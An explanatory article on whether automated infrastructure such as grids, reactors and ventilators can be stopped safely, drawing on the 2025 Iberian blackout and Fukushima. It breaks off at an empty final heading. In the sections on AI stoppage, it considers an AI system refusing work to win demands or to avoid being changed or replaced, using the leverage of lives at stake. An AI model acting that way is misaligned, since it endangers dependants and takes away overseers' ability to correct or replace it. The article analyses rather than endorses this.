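# Whether automated infrastructure can be halted into safe states without loss of life

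## What does it mean to halt an automated service safely?

Power grids, waterworks and hospitals run largely on automatic control. Machines do the second-by-second work, such as holding a voltage steady, filling a tank or pushing air into a patient's lungs. People monitor, correct and repair the machines, and AI systems now do some of the monitoring and correcting. A safe stop can mean that the machinery comes to rest without wrecking itself or hurting anyone nearby. It can also mean that nobody dies for lack of what the machinery supplied, which the first kind of safety doesn't guarantee.

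The blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal is an example. Generators have protective devices that disconnect, or "trip", them from the grid when the voltage strays outside set limits. The voltage in Spain rose fast and generators disconnected in a cascade until both countries' grids had blacked out, according to the expert panel's findings in *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. Within about one second, the grid lost about 930 megawatts from wind and solar plants in five Spanish provinces. Over-voltage protection tripped some of them, Modern Power Systems reported six months later, though the panel did not yet know what had caused most of these trips. A generator that trips in this way is safe, endangers nobody, and stays disconnected until someone restarts it.

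In Portugal, a 77-year-old woman was at home on a ventilator when the power failed at 11:33 local time and the machine switched to its battery, according to Portugal Resident's *77-year-old woman on ventilator died during blackout*. Shortly before four in the afternoon, her daughter noticed that the battery was nearly empty and called for help. Responders took more than half an hour to arrive, and in the meantime the battery ran out. The woman's heart and breathing stopped, and nobody could revive her. The battery details come from a tabloid, and the claim that the power cut caused her death comes from her family. RTP, the Portuguese public broadcaster, reported that the health ministry gave the time of the emergency call as 15:52, said that the woman had several other illnesses, and ordered an audit. There is some doubt about the cause of death, but she was certainly in danger once the battery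 ran down.

Equipment safety concerns what a machine does when it stops, while the safety of dependants concerns what happens to the people who rely on the service once they lose it. Engineers tend to use separate terms for the two. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight US and foreign partners, covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It uses "safety" to mean keeping physical systems, such as a dam or a sewage plant, from harming people or property. It calls keeping a system running "availability" and lists that as a property of security. This division works well enough for most customers of a power grid, but for someone on a ventilator availability is a matter of safety, because losing power could kill them.

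### Stopping, degrading and taking over

A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine or process, left alone, does no harm by its own action. A tripped generator is in a safe state, and so is a train standing at a platform. Equipment is *fail-safe* if it is built so that a fault or loss of power puts it into its safe state, often using a simple spring or weight.

*Fail-operational* equipment keeps working after a fault, perhaps at reduced capacity. The Portuguese ventilator was fail-operational for a little over four hours, on its battery, and after that it had no safe way to fail. A stopped ventilator is not in a safe state if its mask is still strapped to someone who cannot remove it. In *Health System Factors Affecting the Experience of Non-Invasive Ventilation Provision*, New Zealanders with neuromuscular disorders described their fear of suffocating in a power cut because they could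 not take the mask off by themselves. Some had a backup battery from their hospital. Others had to buy their own, and one participant, who had none, put the price at $700.

*Graceful degradation* means that a system loses functions in stages, the least vital first, instead of all at once. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends it for critical systems in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, to keep one failure from setting off a cascade. Power grids have a version of it in automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers so that the rest keep their supply. But load shedding is chiefly a remedy for too little generation. It operated in Spain and Portugal on 28 April, when the problem was too much voltage.

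When automatic control fails, people may be able to take over and work the controls themselves, which is called *manual reversion*. This requires a *human fallback*: people on site who know how to run the process, valves and switches they can physically reach, and procedures that set out what to do and in what order. Staff in a control room are not a fallback if they can open the valve only through the computer that has just failed. A dead grid poses a further problem because many power stations need outside electricity to start. Restarting the grid with generators that don't need it is called a *black start*.

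Whether stopping an automated service seriously harms its users depends mostly on three lengths of time. *Buffer time* is how long users can go without the service before they come to serious harm. *Takeover time* is how long people need to get the service running by hand. *Restoration time* is how long normal automatic service takes to return. Users avoid serious harm if either manual or automatic service is running within the buffer time.

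In the Portuguese case, the buffer was between four and five hours, if the tabloid's times are right. Restoring the grid was always going to take longer than that. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, puts the interruption at ten hours or more, and at 22:55 that night Spain had 55% of its supply back. Nobody could run the Iberian grid by hand for one patient, so a takeover meant getting another source of power, or other help with breathing, to her home. That took a little over half an hour from the emergency call, but the call came when the buffer was almost gone. Takeover time therefore has to start at the moment of the stop and include the time before someone notices the danger and asks for help.

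Buffer time also differs between users, even on the same street. Hospitals typically have their own generators. *Keeping the power on to home medical devices* reports that people with medical devices at home get little guidance on what to do in an outage, and cites design advice that manufacturers might "consider providing or identifying backup power options". After Hurricane Isaac in 2012, hospitals in Louisiana treated people who had come because they could no longer power their medical equipment. Improvised backup power can also be dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that after the Iberian blackout, Spanish authorities were investigating the deaths of three members of one family in Galicia, possibly from a generator's carbon monoxide.

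### The layers of control

Engineers usually picture the control of a plant as a stack of layers, and how much stops when an AI system stops depends on which layer it is in. In a pumping station that keeps a town's water tank full, the bottom layer consists of field devices: a sensor that measures the water level, and the pump and valves that change it. Above them is a local controller, typically a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller. It repeatedly compares the level with a target, called the set point, and switches the pump on or off without human involvement.

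The next layer up is *SCADA* (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer system through which operators watch and command distant equipment. In a NIST example, the control centre polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends a new set point when needed. The systems that plan maintenance and run the business sit above SCADA.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, typically sit at the top, in the business networks. CISA and its partners say predictive models sit lower down, but most of the uses they describe there are advisory. For example, a model flags a pump that looks likely to fail, and an operator decides what to do.

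A plant with dangerous processes also has a safety system that runs alongside the control stack and has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. When a pressure or temperature crosses a threshold, the safety system forces the process into a safe state. NIST describes such systems as often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure of the controls does not disable the protection.

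If the planning software and the AI stop, operators can still choose the set points themselves through SCADA. If SCADA stops too, the local controller can keep filling the tank to the last set point it received. NIST notes that many field devices have local programming so that they can act without instructions from the control centre. If the local controller fails, somebody can drive out to the station and run the pump by hand, provided that the station has hand controls and the utility still employs somebody who knows how to use them. The service gets clumsier at each step, but the town still has water. So losing an AI system at the top of the stack need not, by itself, stop anything below it.

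There are several ways for it to go wrong all the same:

- The lower layers may need the upper ones after all. NIST sketches a case in which a grid operator loses the microwave links that its SCADA system uses. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit has to come off the grid, a substation loses power, and the imbalance sets off a cascading blackout that can reach water treatment and fuel pipelines.
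- Set points go stale. A target that suited the demand at three in the morning may be wrong by breakfast, so a controller running on its last instruction has a shelf life, which may be days for a water tank and much less for a grid.
- People may be too slow. Some processes need responses so quick and so regular that, as NIST observes, humans may be unable to supply them reliably. For those a manual mode exists on paper only.
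- The AI may not be at the top. Some newer local controllers run small predictive models of their own, for tasks that include balancing loads and holding a known safe state. Some equipment now comes with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work at all.

A utility can come to depend on AI and on a supplier's servers without anyone deciding that it should, because replacing an old controller with a newer model during routine maintenance may introduce both. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask suppliers whether a product can run on the premises without a constant connection, and to make sure that every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

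### How an AI system comes to stop

An *AI stoppage* is any event in which an AI system stops doing its work, whether because it fails, people shut it down, or it refuses. All three look the same at a pumping station, where the controller stops receiving new set points. They differ in how much warning they give, how many places they affect at once, and what it takes to end them.

Technical failure is the familiar kind of halt. The software crashes, a link drops, or the model's outputs become so poor that operators stop using them. Outputs can worsen gradually as conditions in the plant move away from the model's training data. CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds in advance at which a plant defaults to non-AI control, which turns a slow failure into a planned stop.

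People can also switch the system off. When the utility running it does so, it normally picks the hour and can staff the control room first. A supplier can do it too, by ending a contract, withdrawing a product or obeying an order from its own government, and the utility may then have no say in the timing. The nine agencies point out that foreign suppliers may have to follow directions that conflict with their customers' interests. A supplier with many customers can stop the same service in many places on the same day, and utilities that would ordinarily lend each other engineers may all need them at once.

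Isolation during a security incident is unusual because the AI may be working properly. Operators who suspect an intruder cut the network connections between systems, which can leave an AI system unable to reach the plant. They act deliberately but in a hurry, and may have to cut other things they would rather keep, such as SCADA links.

In a refusal, the system can do the work but does not. It might decline a single instruction that it was trained to treat as harmful, or decline to continue at all. No part needs replacing, and in principle the work could resume at once. But if the system still holds the connections and permissions through which the plant takes its commands, people must bypass it before they can take over, which adds to the takeover time. Owners who have planned how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, as CISA and its partners advise, have also done much of the preparation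 for a refusal, provided the bypass does not need the AI system's cooperation.

Any of these stops can be abrupt, and some can come with notice and a handover. In a proper handover, people go to the controls while the AI is still running, check the state of the plant against their own instruments, take over one function at a time, and only then let the AI stop. Most of the takeover time therefore passes before the service is at any risk. Notice also lets users lengthen their buffer. With a day's warning, a patient on a home ventilator can charge a second battery or move to a hospital with a generator. But the warning has to reach the patient. A carer in the New Zealand study said of a power cut that "nothing in this house will beep". Notice is of little use to a plant where nobody can work the controls any more, unless it is long enough to find and train somebody.

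### Why anyone asks

People may need to switch off an AI system because it is faulty, an intruder has taken it over, or it is doing something they did not intend and cannot correct. If switching it off would kill patients or leave a city without water, they will hesitate while it keeps running.

Writers on AI risk have also asked whether an AI system could refuse to work in order to win a demand or to keep people from changing or replacing it. Its leverage would depend largely on the same three times. If a utility's staff can take over within the buffer time, they can let the system refuse and run the service themselves, but if they can't, the utility has to bargain or accept the harm.

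A refusal to work may not count as nonviolent if it kills someone. People generally consider striking workers nonviolent, since they attack nobody. An anaesthetist who walks out in the middle of an operation has also only stopped working, but hardly anyone would call that peaceful. The patient has only minutes before coming to harm, there was no notice, and perhaps nobody else in the room can do the job. An AI system in sole charge of a ward of ventilators would be in much the same position, while one that draws up maintenance schedules for pumps would not. If the ward's owners had earlier let go everyone who could have taken over, they would presumably share the blame.

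## Does every machine have a safe state to stop in?

Many machines have a safe state to stop in, and engineers can design them to reach it without a computer, an operator or electricity. But a nuclear reactor stays dangerous long after it has shut down, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

### Stopping by default

The basic method is to use power to hold a machine away from its safe state, so that losing power lets it go there. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip. Instrumentation Tools, a trade site, describes a typical circuit for a valve that must close when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. With a spring-return valve, it works like this:

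1. While the pressure is normal, a pressure switch stays closed and current flows through the circuit.
2. The current powers a solenoid, an electromagnet that lets compressed air through to the shutdown valve.
3. The air pushes the valve open against a strong spring and holds it there.
4. If the pressure passes the limit, the switch opens, the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve.

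A cut cable, a dead controller or a power failure also stops the current and so closes the valve. The consultancy Kenexis reports that process industries such as chemicals and oil refining generally prefer this arrangement. Trains and lifts use the same idea. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so the brakes come on if the train breaks in two. In a lift, springs clamp the brake shut whenever its electromagnet loses current.

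The designer has to decide beforehand which position is safe for each valve. A fuel valve should usually fail closed and a cooling valve open, and a wrong position can do a lot of damage, as happened at a water plant in Richmond, Virginia, in 2025. A valve can also fail in the wrong position because its spring breaks. HSE, the UK's safety regulator, issued a bulletin, *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve*, about a spring-return valve that failed open. Its spring had corroded and snapped, according to the trade magazine *Operations Engineer*. Such a valve looks the same with a sound or broken spring while compressed air holds it open, so the fault can stay hidden until someone needs the valve to close. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* calls for regular tests to find such faults.

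The opposite kind of fault, in which a loose wire stops a healthy plant, is safe but a nuisance. Designers can avoid it with an energise-to-trip circuit, which needs power to act, but a loose wire can then prevent a necessary stop. Foord and Howard's *Energise to trip?* presents the choice as one between safety and availability, though the two overlap for a plant that supplies a hospital with oxygen, as they did for the Portuguese patient.

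A computer can also freeze with its power on and its outputs stuck at their last values. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, a separate countdown that the controller has to reset at short intervals, often several times a second. If the controller freezes, the count runs out, and the timer either restarts the controller or cuts the current to its outputs so that the springs move the equipment to its safe position. A watchdog detects only missed resets, so it would not catch a controller that resets the timer on schedule while sending bad commands, or an AI system that was running normally but refusing to do its job.

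An interlock blocks or forces an action when a certain condition holds. One interlock keeps a lift from moving while its doors are open, and another shuts off a machine's motor when somebody lifts the guard.

### What a safety rating measures

A plant's separate safety system can stop the process even if an AI system sends the ordinary controls a dangerous set point. *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems*, a textbook chapter, notes that chemical processing and nuclear power have used such systems for many decades.

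The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. Both grade each safety function by its *safety integrity level*, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function that a plant needs once a year or less, the SIL limits the average probability that the function fails when called on. At SIL 1 that probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level cuts it tenfold. For functions in constant use, the SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

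These figures cover random hardware failures. The software company itemis explains in its glossary that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a mistake in the specification or the code, so IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods at higher levels. A SIL 3 rating on a computer therefore doesn't mean that anyone has measured its software failing less than once in a thousand demands.

A safety integrity level (SIL) rates how reliably a trip works, not whether stopping is a good idea. A pump with a highly reliable trip can still leave a town without water. Some designers do consider the disruption a stop can cause. A trip has to reach the safe state within the process safety time, the interval before the equipment fails. Gould (2025), an engineer at the contractor Fluor, describes delaying trips where the ordinary controls might recover within that interval, to avoid disrupting utilities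 that take a long time to shut down and restart.

### Three classes of process

What a process needs after it stops puts it in one of three classes.

Lifts and trains are *harmless at rest*, meaning that the stopped machine adds no danger of its own. Passengers may be stuck, which can become serious in a tunnel on a hot day, but rescuers usually have time to reach them.

A nuclear reactor must be tended after it stops. Shutting it down ends the chain reaction, which is the most immediate danger, but the fuel keeps producing heat that has to be removed by equipment, usually with people overseeing it, for days or longer.

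An aircraft in flight and a ventilator in use have no safe state to stop in. Both have to keep working until the aircraft lands or the patient has another way to breathe.

Whether a machine is classed as having a safe state depends on what it is doing at the time. A parked aircraft is harmless at rest, and so is a ventilator that is not in use. The classification also covers only the equipment, not the people who depend on it.

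### The heat that stays after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive fragments keep giving off heat as they decay. Gupta and Forget (2026), in *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC*, put this decay heat at 6 to 7% of a typical reactor's power. A core that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat would therefore still be producing 180 to 210 MW at the moment of shutdown.

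The usual approximation for what follows is the Way-Wigner formula:

H = 0.0622 × P × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

H is the decay heat, P is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is the time the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. Pond and Matos (1996) give the formula in this form in *Nuclear Mass Inventory, Photon Dose Rate and Thermal Decay Heat*. They say they could not find it in either of the Way and Wigner papers that a standard handbook cites for it.

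Suppose the 3,000 MW core has run for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600, and the bracket comes to 0.1944 − 0.0316 = 0.1628. Multiplying by 0.0622 gives 1.01% of full power, or about 30 MW. After one day the bracket is 0.1030 − 0.0316 = 0.0714, which gives 0.44%, or about 13 MW. After a week the core still makes about 7 MW.

Thirty megawatts can boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour, and 13 MW about 21 tonnes. The true figures may well be higher, since Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reproduces a US Department of Energy handbook, gives 2% of full power after an hour and 1% after a day, roughly double the formula's results. On either estimate, someone or something has to keep supplying water or carrying the heat away. Otherwise the water boils off, and the fuel overheats and eventually melts.

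### Fukushima

The automatic shutdown itself worked at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. According to TEPCO, the plant's owner, the control rods went into all three running reactors when the earthquake struck. The plant lost outside power, but the emergency diesel generators started automatically and cooling continued. Then the tsunami flooded the generators and the seawater pumps.

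Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, a cooling device that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor passed through a tank of water, condensed and ran back by natural circulation. The American Nuclear Society estimates that such a tank holds enough water for about eight hours. But an interlock closed the valves on the condenser's pipes if battery power failed. This was ordinary fail-safe design, meant to stop radioactive steam from leaking out of a broken pipe. When the tsunami disabled the batteries, the interlock cut off the cooling even though no pipe had broken.

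Narabayashi (2016), in *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in those circumstances and thinks that a working condenser would soon have brought Unit 1 under control. That may be optimistic, since somebody would have had to refill the tank, but eight hours is a useful buffer. How far the valves closed is uncertain. The Science Council of Japan (SCJ, 2017) estimates that they closed almost completely. TEPCO concluded that the two inside the containment vessel had not closed fully, but could not determine how far open they were. Some battery power came back that evening, and at 18:18 the operators reopened the two outer valves and saw steam. The steam then stopped. The operators had no instruments to check what the controls were doing, but they suspected that the inner valves were shut, and at 18:25 they closed one of the outer valves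 again.

The other two reactors had pumps that ran on steam from the reactors themselves. Unit 2's pump ran for about three days. Operators restarted Unit 3's pump at 16:03 on the day of the tsunami, and it ran for more than 19 hours, although its designers had planned for only four. TEPCO reports that it then shut down automatically and the operators could not restart it.

The fuel melted in all three reactors. Overheated metal in the cores reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, and Narabayashi traces the hydrogen there to Unit 3, from which it flowed through shared exhaust pipes and past valves that had failed open, as designed.

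The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, found no early health effects from radiation among workers or the public after the Fukushima Daiichi accident, but frail hospital patients died in the evacuation. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant that the tsunami also hit, workers restored power by changing cables and replaced ruined pump motors, some with new ones flown in by helicopter. All its reactors shut down safely. Daini had lost less equipment, and its staff had the time and skills to repair what was broken.

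### Why spares fail together

Fukushima Daiichi had spare diesel generators, but most were in basements and flooded together. Narabayashi's damage table shows that two generators above basement level survived, one at Unit 2 and one at Unit 4, but the water had ruined the switchgear needed to distribute their power. TEPCO later blamed the meltdowns on insufficient planning for external events that disable many systems at once.

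A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a safety system has three channels, each with its own sensor and logic, and acts when at least two of them agree. Each channel has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the system fails when exactly two channels fail or when all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

That is more than thirty times better than a single channel. If 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a flood or a calibration error that the same technician made three times, the shared cause adds 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The independent failures, now slightly rarer, contribute about 0.027%, so the system fails about 0.077% of the time, and the shared cause accounts for nearly two-thirds of that. Using five channels with a majority vote cuts the independent part to about 0.001%, but the shared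 0.05% stays the same however many channels the designer adds.

Engineers call the 5% in this example the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as the model that standards such as IEC 61508 still use by default for shared-cause failure. Choosing the value is partly a matter of judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital controls in nuclear plants, describes a scoring method that gives the worst possible design a beta of 0.3, or 30%. With that value, the shared cause in the example would add 0.3%, ten times the figure for independent failures alone.

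Software can be worse still. Three computers running the same program protect well against a failed power supply or a dead chip. But a bug in the program is in all three, so they will make the same mistake at the same moment if they receive the same inputs. For such bugs, beta is close to 1, and the two extra computers add almost no protection. Similarly, if an AI system declines an instruction, a standby copy of the same model will quite likely decline it too.

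One remedy is to run different programs that do the same job and let them vote, but this helps less when the programs fail on the same inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran 48 AI-written versions on a million test cases, and two or more versions failed together on 429 of them. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 115 such cases. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead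 of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of that 387 came from one version that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound partners could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases because at least two of their members shared a mistake. Voting removes failures confined to one version but leaves the shared ones, which the beta factor represents.

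Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among the programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. The programs also failed together more on extreme inputs, which is a concern for emergencies because they tend to produce readings that a controller rarely sees.

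It isn't clear whether better models will be less likely to fail in the same way. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested failed in more distinctive ways. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared answers to test questions, found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Neither study tested plant controllers. For now, a backup model from another supplier is better than a second copy of the same model, but a backup that isn't a model is better than either. A spring or a hard-wired relay has no software, and a trained operator with a hand valve is unlikely to make the same mistake as the program.

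### When the machine has to keep going

Designers choose fail-operational equipment when a fault would leave too little time to reach a safe state. This equipment is usually meant to keep the machine running until it can stop safely. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine, for example, flies to an airport on the other.

A machine that has to keep running after a fault needs more equipment than one that can safely stop. Two computers that check each other are enough for a fail-safe system, because the machine can stop if they disagree. If it has to continue, two are not enough, because the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. With a third computer, the system can follow the majority, but surviving a second fault takes still more equipment. To keep beta low, meaning that few failures disable several channels at once, the channels need separate power supplies, cables and preferably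 rooms. Staff also have to test all this equipment, including the switches that change over between channels.

The Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland illustrates the scale of cooling a reactor needs after shutdown. Narabayashi describes its special emergency cooling system, which has two sets of heat-removal equipment, two diesel generators of its own and a large underground well to absorb the heat. The system can remove at least 36.3 MW, about 1% of the reactor's full power. This is roughly the decay heat an hour after shutdown, according to the Way-Wigner formula. The system runs only if the ordinary cooling fails.

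Few owners will pay for spares for every function, so many systems are designed for graceful degradation, with spares only for the vital functions. An airliner short of electricity can cut power to the galley ovens and keep its flight instruments running. Somebody has to decide the order of the cuts in advance and test each reduced mode as thoroughly as the normal one, because people will first encounter it in an emergency.

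An AI system that fine-tunes a machine is a good candidate to shut down early. If it adjusts a ventilator's settings from breath to breath, the ventilator could continue without it at a fixed rate and pressure. The patient would get cruder care but would keep breathing until a nurse arrived, as long as the fixed mode did not depend on the computer that had failed.

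## How is a power grid shut down and restarted from nothing?

No power grid has an off switch, and nobody shuts down a national grid on purpose. A grid goes dead when generators and lines disconnect faster than the remaining ones can compensate. Each piece of equipment goes to its own safe state as it disconnects, so the grid is usually undamaged. But customers have no power until engineers restore the supply with a black start.

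### Why supply has to match demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to match what customers are using second by second. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The generators in hydro, gas, coal and nuclear plants all spin in step with this frequency. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down. If customers draw less, the machines speed up.

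The more energy the spinning machines hold, the slower the change:

Change in frequency per second = f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and S is the generators' combined rating. H is the inertia, measured as the number of seconds the energy in the spinning machines could supply that rated power. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) puts it at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for the Iberian grid at the time of the 2025 blackout. If H is 2.5 seconds and the missing power is a tenth of S, the frequency of an isolated grid would fall by 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 2.5), or 1 hertz per second. It would drop from 50 hertz to 48, which is close to collapse, in about two seconds. Links to a larger grid slow the fall because machines in other countries share the shortfall. Even so, control room operators can do little in the first few seconds,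 so the early responses have to be automatic.

Voltage also has to stay within limits and, unlike frequency, it varies from place to place. It depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long line that carries little current supplies reactive power, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage.

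### How a grid comes apart

The mildest response to a loss of generation is to use reserves, which are mostly generators running below full output so that they can increase it quickly. In continental Europe, the fastest reserves must start to act within 2 seconds and deliver in full within 30, according to *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). On the day of the blackout, Spain and Portugal had enough reserves to cover the loss of 2,000 MW, or two nuclear units, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry.

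If the reserves fall short, relays in substations automatically cut off blocks of customers as the frequency drops, which is called load shedding. Under European rules, the cuts start at 49 hertz and finish at 48, by which point the relays should have disconnected nearly half of demand. Each relay acts on its own frequency measurement, so the scheme works without SCADA or any AI system.

Below that, automatic protection disconnects equipment to prevent damage. Steam turbines trip because running too slowly can damage their blades, and lines trip when the generators at their two ends fall out of step. The grid may then break into *islands*, separate pieces that each have some generators and some customers. An island can survive if its supply and demand roughly match, but otherwise it collapses too.

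These trips can undo the effect of load shedding. When a generator disconnects to avoid damage, it leaves a bigger shortfall for the others, which may then have to disconnect too.

On 28 April 2025 the Iberian grid went through these stages in about 90 seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report of ENTSO-E's expert panel, explains how the cascade reinforced itself. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Some generators then tripped on high voltage and stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the generators still running.

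The big losses began at 12:32:57 Spanish time, when a transformer near Granada tripped and cut off 355 MW. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, then almost immediately about 930 MW more across five provinces. Spain had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. By 12:33:24 Spain had lost every link to France and Morocco.

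Load shedding operated as designed but was the wrong remedy for high voltage, because cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Some generators also tripped too readily. Setting a generator's protection too cautiously makes that generator safer but puts everyone else's supply at greater risk. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable rules and that some units disconnected immediately during brief spikes they should have ridden out.

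Much of the early blame for the blackout fell on low inertia. Within three weeks, Linnert and colleagues described inertia as low because so much of the supply was solar. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, responded that it was above the recommended 2 seconds. The panel's later simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with more inertia, which largely rules out low inertia as the deciding cause.

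heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that the automatic separation from France protected the rest of the continent. The four nuclear reactors running in Spain shut down safely, and emergency generators powered their cooling. The stop was fairly successful for equipment safety, but it cut off all 31,500 MW that customers in Spain and Portugal had been using.

### Starting from nothing

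A black start begins with the few power stations that can run their own pumps, fans and controls without the grid. In 2017 FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, published a study of eight utilities' restoration plans, which differ in detail but follow much the same order.

**Starting the first unit.** Control room staff call the black-start plants and find out which lines and substations are usable. They also open circuit breakers across the dead area, so that a line doesn't connect a whole city as soon as it is energized. The first plant is often hydroelectric, because falling water turns the turbine and a battery or small diesel engine can power the controls. Some gas turbines can start in a similar way. At one utility in the study, plant staff start the unit on their own if they can't reach the control room, but wait for instructions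 before connecting it.

A black-start unit may fail to start. It may go decades without a real emergency, and an easy test can miss faults that matter in a severe emergency. Several black-start plants can also fail from the same cause, just as flooding disabled generators at Fukushima. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, when the state's grid came within minutes of collapse, most of its designated black-start units had outages or other trouble at some point.

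Next, operators energise a route, called a *cranking path*, from the first unit to a larger power station. An unloaded line raises the voltage at its far end, and if the small generator cannot absorb the reactive power the line produces, the line trips and the crew has to try again. Operators can limit the voltage rise by choosing a short route or connecting a shunt reactor.

At this stage, a nuclear plant needs outside power to take over from the diesel generators that keep its fuel cool, and it usually takes a long time to supply power again. FERC lists nuclear plants among the priority loads, along with the pumping stations on gas pipelines. Gas-fired plants need those stations to deliver their fuel, and some of the stations run on power from the grid.

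Operators reconnect customers in blocks because a generator needs some load to run steadily, but too much at once will stall it. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, reports that the Portuguese operators began with steps of about 5 MW, then 10, then 30.

The formula for frequency shows why operators started with such small loads. Castelo de Bode, one of Portugal's two black-start plants, has a capacity of 159 MW. Assuming an inertia constant of 3 seconds, adding 5 MW of load when the plant is running alone makes the frequency fall at about 0.26 hertz per second until the controls let in more water. Adding 30 MW makes it fall at nearly 1.6 hertz per second, and the water takes time to speed up. Once several big plants are running, adding 30 MW has little effect on the frequency.

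Operators also have trouble knowing how much power a block will draw. After hours without power, every refrigerator and heater on a street may start together, so the street draws much more than usual. Rooftop solar panels cause the opposite problem when they reconnect some minutes after the power returns and feed in electricity that operators can't see or turn down. The ENTSO-E panel warns that this can bring down a newly restarted island.

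One generator in each island adjusts its output to keep the frequency at its target, and the others follow. Operators have to keep spare capacity on that generator for the next block of load. If it trips, the island will probably black out unless another unit can take over.

**Joining the islands.** Two islands can join only when their frequencies and voltages nearly match and their waves rise and fall together. Staff at a substation compare the two sides and close the breaker at the right instant. A badly timed closure sends a violent jolt through the generators and can trip both islands, which undoes hours of work. At all eight utilities, specially trained staff do this at substations chosen in advance.

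If a neighbouring grid is still running, operators can skip much of this and energise lines outwards from the border. The neighbouring grid holds the frequency steady, so operators can reconnect customers in larger blocks.

In a black start, a hospital far from the plants that restart the grid has to wait for the lines in between to be energized, even if it has priority. *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), by the Portuguese grid operator REN, says that hospitals, security forces and transport would have priority, but that power was returning first around the two black-start plants and then in adjacent areas.

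### Batteries and telephones

Substations need electricity to open and close their breakers, run their protective relays and send measurements to the control room. During a blackout, batteries supply this electricity for a limited time. At the utilities in the FERC study, the batteries are typically designed to last at least eight hours, but all eight utilities thought full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day.

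When the batteries run down, the substation stops reporting and its breakers no longer respond to remote commands. A slow restoration can therefore knock out SCADA even if it was working at the start. Field crews can make the batteries last longer by switching off equipment they don't need. Some utilities have put diesel generators at the substations along their cranking paths, and others plan to bring in portable ones. One utility pointed out that fuel trucks may be no use if the depot's pumps have no power or the trucks are behind electric garage doors.

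Mobile phones also work for only a limited time in a blackout, because the masts run on batteries. The utilities expected the public to overload any masts that still worked. Satellite phones have delays, and their capacity is limited when many people try to use them at once. For this reason, utilities with SCADA had their own radio or other wireless systems to reach field crews. If the control room can't reach the plants, it can't tell a crew when to add the next block of load, and a working generator may have to wait.

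### How Spain and Portugal came back

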